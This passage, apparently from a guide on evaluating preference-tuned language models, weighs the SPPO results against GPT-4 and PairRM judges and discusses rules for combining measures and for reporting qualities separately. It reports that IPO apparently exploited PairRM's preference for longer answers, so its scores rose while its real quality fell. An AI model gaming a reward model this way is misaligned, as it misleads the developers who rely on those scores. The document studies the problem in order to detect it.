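SPPO clearly improved on Mistral according to GPT-4. The gains of 11 points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are far larger than the error from the choice of prompts, and most of the AlpacaEval gain remains after controlling for length. The MT-Bench gain of 0.08 is well within that test's random error. Versions of GPT-4 judged the responses on all three benchmarks, so the three results are close to a single piece of evidence about preference.

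GPT-4 did not write or rate the answers used for training, which reduces the risk of preference leakage. Wu and colleagues describe PairRM's own training data as human preferences, but a careful reader would still check it for GPT-4 labels.

SPPO's advantage over Snorkel is much less certain. SPPO scores higher on every benchmark in the table, but its leads on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and the leaderboard average are small enough to be due to chance. Only its 6-point lead on GSM8K is clear. That lead is stronger evidence that SPPO is better at mathematics than that people prefer its answers, and it may not reappear if the models are retrained, since each method was trained only once.

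The PairRM results resemble over-optimisation. According to PairRM, each new round of every method beat the previous one, and the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model. Yet IPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% to 21.1% and then 20.1%, while its answers grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. Wu and colleagues suspect that PairRM favours longer answers and that IPO exploited this. A developer who relied on PairRM alone would have chosen the last IPO model over the first, which had a higher length-controlled win rate.

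Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO did not over-optimise, because using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers still raised the SPPO model's length-controlled win rate by 3.6 points. This shows that PairRM could still pick out answers that GPT-4 judged better, but not that people would prefer them.

The study collected no human votes on any of these models, so the table shows only that GPT-4 prefers SPPO's answers to Mistral's and that SPPO has no clear loss on the fixed-answer tests. A few hundred human comparisons would have been enough to check whether people shared a preference that large.

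A later study, *S-SPPO* (2026), found that this kind of training can break down when the preference model confidently picks a winner between two answers with nearly the same meaning. The model being trained then learns from noise. The revised method reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether people noticed an improvement.

### Averaging, unanimity and choosing afterwards

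The SPPO results also show why the rule for combining measures matters. Averaging the raw gains, such as 11 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.08 on MT-Bench, makes no sense because the scales differ. Dividing each gain by its standard error puts them on a common scale, but an average of AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and the Open LLM Leaderboard would still give GPT-4's verdicts three quarters of the weight, because GPT-4 judges the first three.

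Requiring every measure to rise has the opposite problem, because it can reject a real improvement because of the noisiest measure. SPPO's first two rounds scored 7.21 and 7.49 on MT-Bench, below Mistral's 7.51, while their length-controlled win rates rose to 24.8% and 26.9%. This rule would have rejected the second round over a difference of 0.02. Wu and colleagues could not explain the early drop on MT-Bench.

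A better approach is to give each measure its own role. For example, a developer could decide to adopt B if the 95% interval for the corrected human win rate lies above 50% and no fixed-answer score falls by more than 2 points. The judge's verdicts then help make the human estimate more precise and help the developer choose among early versions, but they are not enough to approve a model on their own. In the invented case above, the developer would not adopt B under this rule, but would have adopted it based on the judge's uncorrected 58%.

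Such a rule works only if the developer writes it down first. Wu and colleagues report that SPPO's best Open LLM Leaderboard average is 66.75 and its best length-controlled win rate is 28.5%, but the first comes from round 2 and the second from round 3. The final model averaged 66.40, slightly below the 66.52 from IPO's first round. Readers can see these differences because the paper includes results for every round. A paper that showed only each method's best score on each benchmark would present scores from different rounds as if they came from one model.

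Developers also need to fix the number of human labels in advance. A developer who keeps adding labels until the interval excludes 50% will eventually conclude that one of two equal models is better. Kher and colleagues note, in discussing earlier work on repeated sampling, that the usual intervals assume a sample size chosen beforehand.

### Reporting qualities separately

Sometimes no single ranking of tuning methods exists. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, applied PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO to the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The researchers scored five qualities:

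| Quality | What it means here | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate and complete answers | DPO and KTO |
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones | PPO and DPO |
| Conciseness | No unnecessary text | PPO, for its balance with proactivity |
| Proactivity | Offering a safe alternative when refusing | PPO, for its balance with conciseness |
| Diversity | Varied answers to the same prompt | Little difference overall |

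The best method depends on what the developer needs. For a reference tool, DPO or KTO looks better, while PPO may suit an assistant that often has to refuse requests politely. An overall win rate would hide this choice because it combines the qualities using the judge's own weighting.

Llama 3.1 70B judged most of these qualities, so the separate scores can still share its errors. Janiak and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 1,920 answers and found 98.4% agreement on safety and 84.8% on proactivity. The safety figure is hard to interpret because it isn't corrected for chance agreement. Llama also drafted the reference answers for two of the safety tests, and people then corrected the drafts. A bias toward its own style would disadvantage all the tuned models on those tests, though not necessarily equally. The methods may also rank differently on models newer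 than LLaMA-7B, which dates from 2023.

### What common patterns suggest

When the measures disagree, the pattern of disagreement suggests what to check next:

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All measures rise | B is probably better, unless the measures share a judge or labels | Use human labels to estimate the size of the gain |
| Only judged scores rise | Longer answers, a style the judge likes, preference leakage, or a real gain that the other tests miss | Compare lengths, try an unrelated judge, collect human labels |
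| Judge and reward model rise, human labels do not | A shared bias or over-optimisation, or too few human labels | Check the human interval, then test an earlier version of B |
| Preference measures rise, fixed-answer scores fall | Lost knowledge, or a new answer format that the scoring program rejects | Read the failed answers and rescore them before deciding whether to accept the loss |
| Human labels rise, judge does not | The judge misses or dislikes something that people value | Rely on the human labels and replace the judge |

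The third pattern is easy to misread because a real gain of 5 points remains possible even if 200 people's votes split evenly. The 95% interval for that split runs from 43% to 57%, and the human result contradicts the judge only if the judge's win rate lies clearly outside it. With an even split, a judge win rate of 70% for B almost certainly overstates the gain, while 55% may be right.

The DPO column in the SPPO study shows the fourth pattern. The length-controlled win rate rose by 5 points, but the GSM8K score fell by almost 10, too much to be chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that tuning towards PairRM's preferences can reduce general ability. Reading 50 of the newly failed answers would probably show whether the model became worse at mathematics or only changed its answer format.
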